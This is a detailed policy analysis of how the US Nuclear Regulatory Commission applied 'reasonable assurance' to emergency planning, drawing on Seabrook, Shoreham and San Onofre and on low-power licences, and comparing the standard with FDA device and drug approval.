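Suppose a plant is ready to start in November, but five of its forty warning sirens won't arrive until March. The plan fails the fifth standard because some people in the ten-mile zone would get no early warning. If the missing sirens cover only a state forest that closes for the winter, the applicant can argue that the gap isn't significant.

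If the missing sirens would have covered 300 homes, the applicant needs a substitute, such as police cars with loudspeakers. The NRC's design target is to warn essentially everyone in the zone within about 15 minutes of officials learning of the emergency. A car that passes ten homes a minute can warn 150 in that time, so two cars could just reach all 300, and a third would add a margin. If the county has only one car on duty at night, half the homes would not be warned in time, and the applicant has not compensated for the missing sirens.

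The applicant could still claim a compelling reason, for example that the region will run short of electricity in January. A shortage has no bearing on whether the 300 households would hear a warning, and it is hard to see how it could support a finding of reasonable assurance that they would be protected. The exception is easiest to defend on one of its two safety grounds.

The plan misses exactly one standard in each of these cases, so counting standards cannot distinguish them. The exception lets the NRC do so, but the NRC must then decide what counts as significant. When someone asked whether the law required it to refuse a new plant that had no approved plan, the NRC cited both the finding of reasonable assurance and this exception.

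### The hospital list at San Onofre

In a dispute over the twelfth standard at San Onofre, a plant in southern California, the courts set a limit on the NRC's freedom to judge what counts as enough. The applicants had no specific medical plans for the public outside the site and argued that they could make arrangements after an accident. In 1982 the NRC's licensing board decided that the standard covered members of the public exposed to dangerous radiation, even if they had no other injury. Despite the missing plans, the board authorised the operating licences on condition that the applicants make medical arrangements within six months.

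An appeal board disagreed about whom the standard covered. It read "contaminated injured individuals" to mean people who had both radioactive material on or in their bodies and some other physical injury. Such patients need special arrangements because hospital staff must treat the injury without spreading the contamination. On that reading, the standard did not cover people who had only been exposed to radiation.

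In 1983 the commissioners agreed with the licensing board on who was covered, but for people who were exposed to radiation and not otherwise injured, they required the applicant only to list local or regional hospitals capable of treating them. The NRC reasoned that these patients were unlikely to need emergency care, so officials would have time to arrange treatment. When the objectors asked whether the listed hospitals would be adequate, the licensing board answered that it was not allowed to "go behind the list".

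A local group called GUARD (Groups United Against Radiation Danger) took the NRC to court and won in February 1985. Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that a list of existing hospitals was not an arrangement for medical services. She reasoned that the slow onset of radiation sickness might justify leaving exposed people out of the standard, but could not explain why a standard that covered them required almost no preparation. The NRC had also suggested that residents could seek a waiver of the usual rule if local hospitals were inadequate. Ginsburg took this as close to an admission that the list did not deal with the problem.

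The ruling left the NRC considerable freedom. It could examine the hospitals around San Onofre, reconsider who counted as "contaminated injured", or define what genuine arrangements would involve. The court did not expect anyone to build hospitals, but the agency could not meet a requirement for advance arrangements without requiring some arrangements to be made.

Later that month, an NRC licensing board took a similarly practical view of the sirens at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. Eddleman, a local objector, argued that they would not wake people between 1 and 6 a.m., particularly those with closed windows and running air conditioners. The applicants asked the board to dismiss the complaint because the sirens followed federal guidelines. The board refused because the guidelines were not legally binding and because most people have slept through a passing fire engine or ambulance.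 It told the applicants to address at the hearing whether the sirens would wake virtually everyone.

### The beaches at Seabrook

The objectors at Seabrook wanted the NRC to consider how much radiation people would receive in an accident. Large crowds visited the beaches near the plant on summer weekends, and few of the buildings there offered much protection. The licensing board refused to admit written testimony that Massachusetts offered from four experts on possible accidents, the doses the beach crowd might receive and the resulting health effects.

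The objectors argued that no one could judge protective measures "adequate" without asking how well they would protect people. Some commissioners had preferred "adequate" to "appropriate" when they wrote the rule in 1980, because they thought it implied effective reductions in dose. The NRC also used dose limits when it approved reactor sites. The objectors concluded that the plant should not run if no workable plan could protect the beach crowd. Their lawyer agreed in court that the difficulty lay in the choice of site.

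The commissioners answered that the sixteen standards already drew on studies of many kinds of accident. A prediction for a particular accident would depend on the weather, season and time of day, and a plan written around that prediction might be less useful in a different accident. They also compared emergency plans to the lifeboats on a passenger ship, which are essential but only "a second or third line of defense". The NRC could therefore set dose limits for choosing a site without setting them for the emergency plan.

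In January 1991 the D.C. Circuit accepted the NRC's reading. The court would overturn an agency's reading of its own rule only if that reading plainly conflicted with the text, and the NRC's did not. Buckley still called the objectors' interpretation "certainly plausible, perhaps even desirable as a matter of policy". The decision shows only that the NRC was allowed to ignore the dose evidence, and does not settle whether doing so was wise.

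The two rulings seem to conflict but are compatible as law. In *GUARD*, the NRC had required only a list to meet one standard. At Seabrook, it applied the standards more seriously but refused to judge the whole plan by its results. The licensing board asked, for example, whether New Hampshire had properly considered sheltering people at the beach. It found that evacuation would nearly always be better, and that the state had identified shelters and buses for the estimated 2 per cent of visitors without their own transport. Buckley concluded that meeting the standards had to be more than a formality, because each part of the plan had to be adequate and workable.

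The courts treated waivers differently, however. In 1985 Ginsburg took the possibility of a waiver as evidence that the hospital list was inadequate. In 1991 Buckley noted that the Seabrook objectors could have submitted their dose evidence with a request to waive the ordinary rule and impose stricter requirements, but had not. A waiver was better than no route, but it required the objectors to prove that Seabrook was a special case before the NRC would consider evidence about whether the plan would work.

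### Meeting the standards without protecting people

A plan can meet all sixteen standards and still leave many people exposed to radiation. Two reactors could have equally good sirens, training and hospitals, but the ten-mile zone around one might take two hours to evacuate and the zone around the other eight. Both applicants must give the NRC realistic estimates of those times, and it can reject a plan whose estimate is wrong. But neither applicant has to meet a time limit, so the NRC can accept a plan with a very slow evacuation if the estimate is accurate.

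In a 1986 letter to FEMA about Seabrook, the NRC's lawyers confirmed that emergency plans were meant to reduce the doses people received across a wide range of accidents (NRC, 1986). The plans did not have to guarantee that nobody would be harmed, complete an evacuation within a set time or cope with the worst possible accident. Planners needed accurate estimates of evacuation times so that officials could decide sensibly whether to tell people to leave or stay indoors.

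The owners' lawyer had argued that the plans need not deal with an early release of radioactivity, but the NRC replied that they must. Federal guidance assumed that a major release could begin as little as half an hour after an accident started. The operator had up to 15 minutes after declaring an emergency to notify officials, who then had to be able to warn the public within another 15. So in the fastest accidents the rules covered, people might hear the first siren just as the release began, before the evacuation had started.

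The NRC's reply argues persuasively against using a single accident as the test. If regulators judged every plan by a fast release on a hot Sunday afternoon in July, planners might prepare for that case and neglect a slow release on a January night. Reactor design and siting should also provide most of the public's protection. The reply is a weaker argument for excluding dose estimates altogether. The experts at Seabrook proposed to examine a range of accidents, and the board could have given little weight to the unlikely ones.

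The Seabrook case also exposed a problem with combining this approach and the exception in (c)(1). In November 1989 an appeal board found four faults in the New Hampshire plan. Two days later the licensing board authorised full power anyway. Eleven days after that, it published its reasons for treating the faults as insignificant. The commissioners upheld the decision in March 1990, and the plant got its full-power licence that month.

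The faults concerned four groups:

- **Schoolchildren.** The plan might have needed written agreements with the school staff who would accompany them. The commissioners thought enough staff would go, and saw no sign that the evacuation would be slower without them.
- **People needing special transport.** A survey might have miscounted them, but probably not by enough to require more vehicles.
- **Patients on advanced life support.** The evacuation times were uncertain, but the commissioners did not think the error would lead officials to choose shelter over evacuation. These patients were at only two locations.
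- **Beach visitors.** The plan did not explain how to shelter them in the rare cases where that would be best. The commissioners considered this insignificant because evacuation was the main measure and the beach buildings offered only "trivial" protection.

Each of these judgements looks reasonable on its own, but to decide that a fault was insignificant, the commissioners had to consider how much difference it would make to the people affected. They had refused to hear expert evidence on how much radiation the beach crowd might receive, yet they counted the beach buildings' poor protection as a reason to license the plant without a sheltering plan. New Hampshire later made its plan consistent by removing general beach sheltering, except for an option to shelter in place. The licensing board then declared the issue resolved, although the buildings protected people no better than before.

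An applicant could excuse a missing detail by pointing to its small effect on protection, but objectors could not challenge a plan that met the standards by pointing to a flaw with a large effect. The commissioners could answer that their comparisons were rough and practical, while the experts wanted to calculate doses from hypothetical accidents. That difference in method is real, but it does not explain why the two sides were treated differently. A fairer rule would have let both present evidence about the effect on people, with limits on how many accidents they could argue about.

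### Zones that shrink with the hazard

In 2023 the NRC made dose calculations central to emergency planning for reactors that are much smaller than existing plants or use different technology. Its rule, *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies*, offers these reactors an alternative to the sixteen standards. Large conventional reactors keep the ten-mile and 50-mile zones.

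Under the alternative, the applicant calculates how far from the reactor a person could receive more than 1 rem over four days, roughly what an average American gets from natural background radiation in three years. The calculation accounts for the likelihood of different accidents, what they would release and how quickly, and the weather. The emergency planning zone covers the area where the dose could exceed that level and where people would need prompt protective measures arranged in advance. The applicant must then show through drills and exercises that its staff can carry out the main emergency tasks. If the zone ends at the site boundary, the NRC can license the plant without an off-site emergency plan or a finding from FEMA.

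There is a strong case for scaling the emergency planning zone to the reactor. A reactor with a tiny fraction of Seabrook's fuel could release much less radioactive material, and requiring its owner to plan for the same ten miles would use money and officials' time for little benefit. But the size of the zone now depends heavily on the applicant's estimate.

Suppose a hypothetical small reactor has an estimated dose of 4 rem at 200 metres, falling to 1 rem at about 500 metres. If the site boundary is at 600 metres, the plant needs no off-site plan. But if the true dose is twice the estimate, it is 8 rem at 200 metres and, at the same rate of decline, does not fall to 1 rem until about 800 metres. The plant would then need a plan for people outside its boundary. An error of that size is easy to imagine for a design with little operating history, and only a planning zone that extends beyond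 the site boundary provides some protection against it.

The reforms now under way may bring further changes. The proposed Part 53 would let applicants choose between the 2023 approach and the older planning standards. The revision under Executive Order 14300 also covers the emergency planning sections of Part 50. If rethinking low-dose risk under that order led the agency to raise the planning threshold from 1 rem to 2, the zone in the example would shrink back to about 500 metres even with the higher dose, and the people beyond the fence would again have no off-site plan.

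## Can a plant be licensed when state and local governments refuse to plan?

The NRC granted full-power licences to two reactors even though neighbouring governments had refused to help plan for an accident. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, went into service, but Shoreham, on Long Island, closed without entering commercial service.

The Shoreham nuclear plant stood in Suffolk County, New York. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), claimed that it cost $5.6 billion to build, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant*. A serious accident could have meant evacuating up to 160,000 residents from 160 square miles, along with three hospitals, eight large nursing and adult homes and two prisons. According to an appeal board in the NRC's *In the Matter of Long Island Lighting Company* (1985), the county and the state had generally supported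 the plant for years and helped with its emergency plans. The county began to reconsider in early 1982. It resolved that no local plan could adequately protect its residents and, by the NRC's account, decided on 17 February 1983 to take no part in planning beyond the plant's boundary. The state sided with the county.

### What Congress had allowed

The county asked the NRC's licensing board to end the case, arguing that a plant could not be licensed without a government's emergency plan. The board refused. Later in 1983, the commissioners agreed with the board in decision CLI-83-13 that the NRC had to consider any plan LILCO might submit.

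Section 109 of the 1980 law that funded the NRC required the agency to look first for a state or local emergency plan that met its guidelines. If there was no such plan, the NRC could still license a plant based on a "State, local, or utility plan" that gave reasonable assurance that running the plant would not endanger public health and safety.

That wording was a compromise. The Senate had wanted to make approved state and local plans a condition of every licence, and had rejected a proposal to let the NRC write an interim plan where a state's plan was deficient. The House had wanted the NRC only to identify the states without adequate plans and tell Congress what further powers it needed. The committee that reconciled the two bills said it did not want to penalise an applicant because a state or locality had submitted no plan.

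So a company's plan could count. But Congress did not say what should happen if state law barred the company from carrying it out. It also did not explain how safe the public had to be. When a congressman asked about this in 1990, the NRC's chairman answered that the law's history did not show what level of risk Congress had in mind.

### A plan the company could not lawfully carry out

On 26 May 1983, LILCO filed a "transition plan" under which its own employees, federal agencies and private contractors would do all the work outside the plant. LILCO's lawyers said the plan would apply until the authorities became involved, and that the company's workers would then answer to the state and county.

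Opponents filed almost 100 objections. In the first ten, they argued that state or local law barred LILCO from doing certain jobs, including directing traffic, towing cars off public roads, sounding the sirens and telling people whether to leave. In February 1985 a New York court agreed that a private company could not perform key functions in the plan.

LILCO accepted that reading of state law but argued that the Atomic Energy Act overrode the state's laws. It also argued that the state and county would respond in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand (the "realism" argument), and that the NRC's rules did not require most of the forbidden jobs anyway (the "immateriality" argument). The licensing board settled many of the other planning disputes in LILCO's favour but rejected all three arguments in April 1985. The appeal board upheld that result in October (ALAB-818). The NRC's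 staff largely supported the outcome.

The appeal board addressed the conflict with federal law by reasoning that New York had passed its traffic and police laws long before, for reasons unrelated to nuclear power. The Supreme Court had already let a state stop new reactors on economic grounds, so a state law could be valid even if it made a licence impossible to get. LILCO protested that the licensing board had in effect removed the "utility plan" option from the 1980 law. The appeal board replied that a company could still fill gaps in a government's plan. At Indian Point, north of New York City, the owner had worked with the state to keep a reactor running after a county did not take part in the planning. The board said that if New York now had "an eleventh hour veto" over Shoreham, LILCO should take its complaint to the legislature.

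The board's answer is more consistent with the law's legislative history than with its text. Congress had declined to give the NRC power over unwilling states, but it had also listed a utility plan as an alternative, without requiring a government to help carry it out.

On realism, the board was willing to assume that officials would respond in good faith, but not that they would respond well. The NRC had written its planning rules because improvisation had served the public badly at Three Mile Island. LILCO's plan and its supporting volumes were at least eight and a half inches thick and included more than 50 job titles. The board saw no reasonable basis for thinking that officials who had never used the plan could step in at the last moment and run the evacuation.

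LILCO's immateriality argument was stronger than its reception suggests. LILCO estimated that an evacuation would take about an hour and a half longer without traffic control than with it, but no longer than evacuations at other plants. The NRC had never set a maximum evacuation time. The appeal board answered that the rules required a range of protective actions, and that Shoreham needed more than "an aspiration that the public will be able to fend for itself". That may be right, but the board did not explain how much slower an evacuation could get before the range became too narrow.

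### Three meanings of an adequate plan

The NRC's acting general counsel thought the commissioners had never decided what they were asking for. Malsch (1986), in *Commission Review of Shoreham Appeal Board Decision on the Realism and Immateriality*, gave them three possible meanings of an "adequate" plan:

- **The company's best.** The company has done everything reasonable and feasible in its circumstances. LILCO would very likely pass, and no government would have a veto.
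- **What cooperation ordinarily achieves.** The plan does what a company and willing governments can usually do together. LILCO would have great difficulty passing, and the governments would have a strong say, perhaps a virtual veto.
- **A fixed benefit.** The plan gives reasonable assurance of reducing people's radiation doses by a certain amount. This was the strictest meaning and the furthest from the agency's practice.

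Suppose an evacuation would take six hours with police directing traffic and eight hours without them. If the company only has to do its best, eight hours is acceptable because it has no police to send. If it must match what cooperation would achieve, eight hours fails, although Malsch suggested a looser version that would accept similar but not equal protection. If the plan must reduce doses by a fixed amount, the evacuation time alone isn't enough to judge it. If most of the dangerous accidents would release their radioactivity within three hours, the plan might fail even with police help.

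A standard based on the company's best efforts is a standard of reasonable care. It measures the applicant's conduct, so a company could meet it at a site where nobody could protect the public. The version based on cooperation comes closer to reasonable assurance because it at least compares the protection people would get at the site with what people get elsewhere.

Malsch described the cooperative standard as the closest to current practice, but he thought the commissioners lacked the facts to apply it. Only the traffic delay had been quantified, at about an hour and a half in good weather and three hours in bad. Nobody had established how much longer it would take to warn the public if officials had not prepared. He recommended reversing the appeal board and holding more hearings. Under his draft decision, the commissioners would have accepted protection "generally comparable" to what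 cooperation could achieve, even if that ruled out some protective actions in a few very unlikely accidents.

### The commissioners reverse

The commissioners reversed the appeal board in 1986, in CLI-86-13. They reasoned that state and county officials would have a legal and public duty to help in a serious accident, and that their best effort would draw on LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". The First Circuit quoted that passage as the source of the realism doctrine in *The Commonwealth of Massachusetts, Petitioner, v. United States of America* (1988).

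The commissioners also held that LILCO's plan might qualify under the existing exception for plans that do not meet all the standards, if it still provided reasonable assurance. They described the aim of emergency planning as "reasonable and feasible dose reduction under the circumstances".

The last three words leave Malsch's question open. If a government's refusal counts as one of the circumstances, the company need only do its best without help, but if only the roads, weather and number of residents count, it must come close to what a willing government could achieve. The same LILCO plan could pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

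### Massachusetts and the 1987 rule

The same problem had reached Seabrook by then. New Hampshire took part in planning for that plant, but the ten-mile zone extended into Massachusetts, where Governor Michael Dukakis refused in 1986 to submit plans for the communities inside it. The plant's owners wrote a plan for those communities themselves. *Emergency Offsite Planning and Nuclear Power Plants* (Bagdasarian, 1990) lists Ohio as a third state that blocked a reactor by withholding cooperation.

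In March 1987 the NRC proposed writing the realism doctrine into its regulations. It received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters forwarded by Congress and the White House, and petitions with about 16,300 signatures. When members of Congress and Dukakis pressed for a record of the agency's contacts with nuclear companies about the rule, the NRC's chairman called the request "wholly inappropriate" and promised to base the decision on the public record.

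The final rule took effect on 3 December 1987. It required the NRC to judge a company's plan by the same sixteen standards as a government's, while allowing for the governments' absence and whatever the company did to make up for it. The NRC conceded that, of the plants then awaiting a licence, the rule applied only to Shoreham and Seabrook. It denied that the rule guaranteed either plant a licence, and said it could have decided both cases without the rule.

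### Testing the doctrine

The realism doctrine amounts to an argument with two premises:

1. In a real emergency, state and local officials will do their best to protect the public.
2. Their best effort will generally follow the company's plan.
3. Therefore the NRC can judge the plan as if those officials were taking part.

The conclusion does not follow. Officials might have the right plan and try their hardest, yet still carry it out badly because they had never practised. The argument also needs the premise that unrehearsed officials could do the job well enough.

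The 1987 rule treated officials' best efforts as a "reality" and allowed the NRC to presume that they would generally follow the company's plan. But the NRC still had to determine, case by case, whether their response would be adequate. On paper, this made the rule more careful than the argument as people often summarise it.

Officials who refuse to plan for an accident would almost certainly still try to protect people if one happened. Governor Mario Cuomo of New York announced in December 1983 that if Shoreham ran and had an accident, the state and county "would help to the extent possible". LILCO also cited a New York law requiring local chief executives to use their staff and equipment in a disaster. By 1985 Suffolk's county executive was promising to respond, although the county's resolutions against the plant remained in force. None of the parties who challenged the 1987 rule seriously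 disputed that officials would try to protect people.

Massachusetts, New York and several citizens' groups challenged the NRC's presumption that state and local governments would follow the company's plan in an emergency. They argued before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, that the NRC could not reasonably expect governments to follow plans they had refused to help write. The court disagreed. It reasoned that a government might oppose a plant, or believe that planning for its site was impossible, and still follow the only plan available once an accident began. The court called this common sense, and added that nobody contested the evidence that governments prefer a planned response to an improvised one.

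That is persuasive about the choice between a plan and no plan, but less so about the details. A county official who had argued for years that the roads could not handle an evacuation might well tell people to stay indoors when the company's plan called for them to leave.

The governments could rebut the presumption, and the rule gave the example of offering an adequate plan of their own that they would actually use. But offering one would remove the main obstacle to the licence, and a county that believed no plan could be adequate could not do so without giving up its case. The court noted that the rule did not exclude other kinds of rebuttal. Evidence that the police had never seen the company's plan, for instance, might have worked.

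The best evidence that governments could not carry out an emergency plan they had refused to prepare for came from Illinois, which had twelve licensed reactors and got on well with its nuclear industry. Its governor, Thompson (1987), urged the NRC to drop the rule and endorsed comments by his Department of Nuclear Safety. Since Three Mile Island, Illinois had replaced its 68-page manual with a nine-volume plan. The department trained more than 10,000 emergency workers and volunteers, and had taken part in 25 exercises since 1980.

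Even so, the drills kept exposing faults. In one, officials had trouble starting the emergency broadcasts. The department also found too few staff at some local response centres, too little information for residents, and no written procedures for medical workers. It worked with the companies and local governments to fix these problems, and concluded that its plan would not work in a real accident unless everyone practised it. The department had an interest in defending its own work, but it did not appear to want to keep reactors shut. When floods blocked some evacuation routes around the Zion plant in September 1986, its staff patrolled the roads so that the plant could keep running. If trained and willing officials made these mistakes in rehearsal, untrained ones would probably make more in an accident.

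LILCO could reasonably reply that its own workers would do most of the work, so officials might only need to authorise them, and that the county executive had told employees to study the plan. LILCO had also asked the licensing board at the outset to consider a version that the county would carry out, but the board let it present only the version it would carry out alone. The company was therefore not wholly to blame for the lack of evidence about how officials would perform. But nobody had measured how long officials would take to authorise the company's workers or to decide whether to evacuate.

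Getting that evidence was hard. Malsch had warned that LILCO might need subpoenas to make officials testify about what they would do, and that they would probably resist hypothetical questions. An NRC licensing board later had to deal with sanctions in a dispute over evidence about realism, including a Suffolk County emergency operations plan.

The First Circuit upheld the rule as written because the NRC's prediction was reasonable, and left opponents free to challenge the rule's use at a particular plant. It did not decide whether officials could carry out either company's plan. When the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the doctrine implicitly assumed officials would have the resources, the court answered that it contained no such assumption. That answer may have helped the objectors more than it seemed to, because if the NRC cannot assume the resources exist, an applicant presumably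 has to show that they do.

### A veto against an assumption

A government that refuses to plan can cause the very deficiency it objects to. Suffolk County claimed that no plan could protect its residents, but the appeal board rejected LILCO's plan chiefly because the county and state would not take part and state law kept the company from acting in their place. If refusal alone were enough to block a license, nobody would need to determine whether the roads could carry the evacuation traffic. The county had also supported the plant for years while LILCO was spending money on it. Bagdasarian recalls that before 1979 Congress had avoided requiring state approval of emergency plans, partly because it feared anti-nuclear states would use that requirement to block reactors. He thought federal intervention could stop opponents from using emergency planning that way.

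The governments also had a serious case. In 1979 the NRC had acknowledged that they had the primary responsibility for protecting the public in an emergency. When it issued the planning rules in 1980, it accepted that their inaction might restrict some reactors, and compared this to their existing powers over land use. The agency later stressed that it had meant a possible restriction, not an automatic veto, and its wording supports that. But if county officials sincerely believed that no evacuation could work, taking part would have meant publicly supporting a plan they thought would fail. Under the realism doctrine, the more certain it was that their sense of duty would lead them to try to save residents, the stronger the company's case for licensing a plant they considered unsafe.

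The NRC was right not to treat the refusal as proof that the public could not be protected, and it was reasonable to presume that officials would respond. But the rule required assurance that protective measures "can and will be taken", and officials' willingness was easier to establish than their ability. Realism offers a good deal of support for the claim that they would act, but very little for the claim that they could carry out the measures. A fair test would have presumed the officials' effort and then required evidence, from drills or at least from careful estimates, of how much delay and additional radiation dose would result from an unrehearsed response. Malsch's draft included roughly that requirement.

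### Different endings

Seabrook kept the full-power licence it received in 1990. Shoreham received one in 1989, but a 1986 law had already given the state another way to stop the plant by creating the Long Island Power Authority, which could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close it. The authority later told the NRC that LILCO and New York had decided not to operate Shoreham and had not needed federal approval for that decision. In December 1990 it sent the NRC its plan for decommissioning the reactor. New York had lost the argument over emergency planning, but it could still negotiate with LILCO because the company operated in the state. Massachusetts lacked that leverage over Seabrook because the plant was in New Hampshire.

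LILCO's problem would arise under any safety standard that an applicant cannot meet alone. LILCO could have a weak pump replaced, but it could not appoint a police force or make a county hold a drill. According to Malsch, the company had already done pretty much all it could. More effort or money from LILCO would not have secured the governments' cooperation, so the regulator had to refuse the licence, accept less protection or assume that others would provide the missing protection.

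A plant also depends on state and local governments after it is licensed. The NRC observed in 1980 that a government usually decides on a site once but must commit to emergency planning repeatedly. State employees, not plant staff, patrolled the roads around Zion. If that kind of help stops, a finding of reasonable assurance that relied on it can become false even though nothing inside the reactor has changed.

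Regulators can reduce the problem by raising it before the company has spent its money. By 1990 the NRC had a new procedure for approving sites early that required applicants to identify physical features, such as limited routes out of the area, that could seriously impede emergency planning. On Long Island, that might have forced an argument about the roads before construction began. But Suffolk County would still have been free to change its mind, as it did more than eight years into construction.

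## When may a regulator grant permission before every requirement is met?

In June 1985 an NRC licensing board authorised LILCO to test the Shoreham reactor at up to 5 per cent of full power, although nobody knew whether the plant would ever have an acceptable evacuation plan. This was a conditional licence, which limits scope, power or duration, or gives the holder duties to carry out afterwards. The AEC had used the same idea in its two-step licence for the Fermi reactor. Drug regulators have issued many more conditional permissions, so their experience is a better guide to whether the missing evidence is ever produced.

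### What a condition can limit

A regulator that grants permission early accepts some risk that it could have avoided by waiting. Each kind of condition on the permission limits a different part of that risk.

| Condition | What it limits | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on power or scope | The size of the worst accident, or the number of people exposed | The danger does not shrink in step with the cap |
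| Hold point, a stage the holder may not pass without fresh approval | Harm from going further before a test result is in | The regulator treats the next approval as a formality |
| Expiry date | How long a mistaken permission lasts | Renewal becomes routine |
| Interim compensating measure | The extra risk from a missing safeguard | The substitute is weaker than it looked, or becomes permanent |
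| Duty to produce evidence | How long the regulator stays ignorant | The study runs late or answers a different question |
| Power to withdraw | Harm after bad news arrives | The regulator hesitates, or the harm is already done |

Reactor licences have used most of these. The NRC's general rule on operating licences, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a licence to cover any unfinished construction and include whatever limits will keep the public safe during that work. Congress once created something close to a hold point in a statute, reproduced in LegalFix's *Temporary operating license*, that capped a company's first temporary licence at 5 per cent of full power and required the company to petition again to go higher. Congress granted the authority to issue these licences only for a limited period.

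A low-power licence would work as a hold point for the plant with the untested backup pump. Using police cars in place of the late sirens is an interim compensating measure. The cars would no longer compensate for the missing sirens if the sirens were delayed another three months and the county had meanwhile sent one of the cars elsewhere.

### Why the hazard is smaller at 5 per cent power

The NRC can grant a low-power licence without making a finding on state and local emergency plans. Under the current rule, in the eCFR's *Emergency plans*, it must still find reasonable assurance that the plant's own emergency arrangements are adequate, including those for calling in outside help and keeping officials informed.

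The reasons are mostly physical. The harm to the public in an accident would come from fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium splits. According to the NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* (1988), a core that runs continuously at 5 per cent power holds about a twentieth of the dangerous fission products it would hold at full power. It also needs far less cooling. Ten hours after losing its coolant, a typical pressurised-water reactor would need less than 10 gallons of water a minute to carry away the remaining heat, which the plant's ordinary pumps can supply. Even in the worst of the unlikely accident sequences, the operators would have at least ten hours to act before a release, compared with as little as half an hour at full power.

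Objectors answered that the fission products that matter most to health build up within eight to forty days. They were right about the timing. Iodine-131, for example, has a half-life of eight days, so in a reactor running steadily it reaches half its maximum after eight days and about 97 per cent after forty. But that maximum is proportional to the reactor's power, so at 5 per cent power it is a twentieth of the full-power amount. The amount of long-lived substances such as caesium-137 depends on the total energy the reactor has produced, and three weeks at 5 per cent power produces about as much energy as one day at full power. Many actual tests take place below 1 per cent of full power, and those at 3 or 4 per cent usually take only a day or two.

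The objectors had a stronger argument about the chance of an accident. The NRC conceded that crews have less experience during the first tests and that a new plant is more likely to contain undiscovered defects. Some tests also involve switching off selected safety systems. If these factors made an accident five times as likely, but the release was a twentieth of the size, the expected harm would be a quarter of that at full power. The cap on power can therefore offset a large increase in the chance of an accident, but not an unlimited one.

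The rule caps power at 5 per cent but sets no time limit. When commenters objected, the NRC replied that it would license only testing and training, and that running at 5 per cent for more than a few weeks would be uneconomic. That is probably true, but a fixed end date would have been easier to enforce.

The NRC claimed that a significant release was so unlikely that a full plan was unnecessary. It acknowledged that without a tested plan there could not be "the same kind of reasonable assurance" about measures to protect people off-site. This is a defensible use of reasonable assurance because the NRC relaxed a requirement in proportion to the hazard.

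The rule's timing made it look less principled. Stello (1988), in *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements*, told the commissioners that the need for the rule arose at Seabrook, where an appeal board had considered whether the plant needed a system for promptly warning the public before low-power tests. The new rule dropped that requirement. The NRC argued that the requirement had never fitted its 1982 safety analysis, and it had a good case on the physics. But some commenters understandably accused the agency of writing a general rule to get one plant running.

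### Shoreham's irradiated fuel

Governor Cuomo and Suffolk County asked the D.C. Circuit to stop the tests at Shoreham. They argued that the NRC's 1977 environmental review had never considered that the plant might not operate at full power. In that case, the tests would leave the reactor radioactive without producing any electricity.

On 3 July 1985 the court refused to stop the reactor tests. In *Cuomo v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985), the judges found it virtually impossible to predict how long the state and county would hold out. Suffolk's county executive had issued an order in May suggesting the county might cooperate, but the state courts had apparently nullified it in June. The judges accepted that irradiating the reactor was irreversible, but held that harm to workers or the public was too unlikely to justify stopping the tests. They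 were also unimpressed by LILCO's complaints about the cost of delay, since the company had hired experts and bought equipment before it had a licence.

Cuomo and the county had also warned that their case would become pointless once LILCO had finished testing. The court replied that this restated their claim about irreversible harm, and cited an earlier decision that testing does not make such claims moot. In March 1987 it dismissed the case as moot because LILCO had conducted the tests, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1987). The court never decided whether the NRC should have reconsidered its environmental review, which is a concern for anyone relying on a later hearing to correct an early permission.

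Critics of low-power licences also fear that contaminating a plant creates pressure to license it fully. A clean reactor is fairly cheap to abandon, but a contaminated one needs decommissioning, which gives its owner another reason to insist on running it. Justice Douglas had made a similar argument about money already spent on construction.

The extra pressure at Shoreham was probably small compared with the billions LILCO had already spent, and the plant closed despite getting its full-power licence. But the contamination did create expenses. An NRC order describes 33 barge trips to carry 560 slightly irradiated fuel assemblies from Shoreham to the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, despite New Jersey's attempt to get a hearing.

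Commenters on the 1988 rule complained that the NRC had let LILCO irradiate Shoreham unnecessarily. The agency answered that this was a matter for individual cases. In the Shoreham case, it had reasoned that there is always some chance that the final licence will be refused. That chance is remote at most plants, but at Shoreham two governments were working to get the licence refused.

The tests also could not help with the question that was delaying the full licence. Low-power testing checks equipment such as control rods and neutron instruments, some of which nobody can fully test before the reactor starts. It cannot show whether the county's police would direct traffic in an evacuation. LILCO's own witness did not expect the tests to reveal major problems, though he said the possibility could not be ignored. Finding defects early would have saved time if the full licence had been likely.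 With the licence in serious doubt, the NRC had permitted a small, well-contained risk in exchange for evidence that might never be useful.

### Reasonable assurance for a medical device

American medical law also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance." Before a company can sell a high-risk device such as an artificial heart valve, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The FDA defines both parts of that test in 21 CFR 860.7. A device is safe enough if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings, and if the evidence shows no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

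The regulation also defines "valid scientific evidence". The FDA can rely on well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, trials without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. It will not rely on isolated case reports, random experience, reports without enough detail to evaluate, or unsupported opinion. Evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, unless the agency decides that other evidence is sufficient.

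Suppose a company tests a new heart valve on 300 patients without a control group, and 24 of them (8 per cent) die within a year. Hospital records show that 15 per cent of earlier patients with the older valve died within a year. The FDA can consider this study, but the comparison does not show that the new valve is safer if the earlier patients were much sicker. The regulation specifies what kinds of evidence the company may submit, and the agency judges how much is enough.

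The NRC's standard has no such list. Under the device standard, regulators also weigh a device's benefits against its risks to the same patient, whereas a reactor must provide adequate protection however useful its electricity would be. A patient who will die without a new heart valve can sensibly accept a risk that people living near a reactor need not accept.

### Approving a drug on a surrogate measure

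The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after patients pressed for more flexibility. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate measure, a stand-in that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial succeeds, the drug gets regular approval, and if it fails, the FDA may remove that use from the label.

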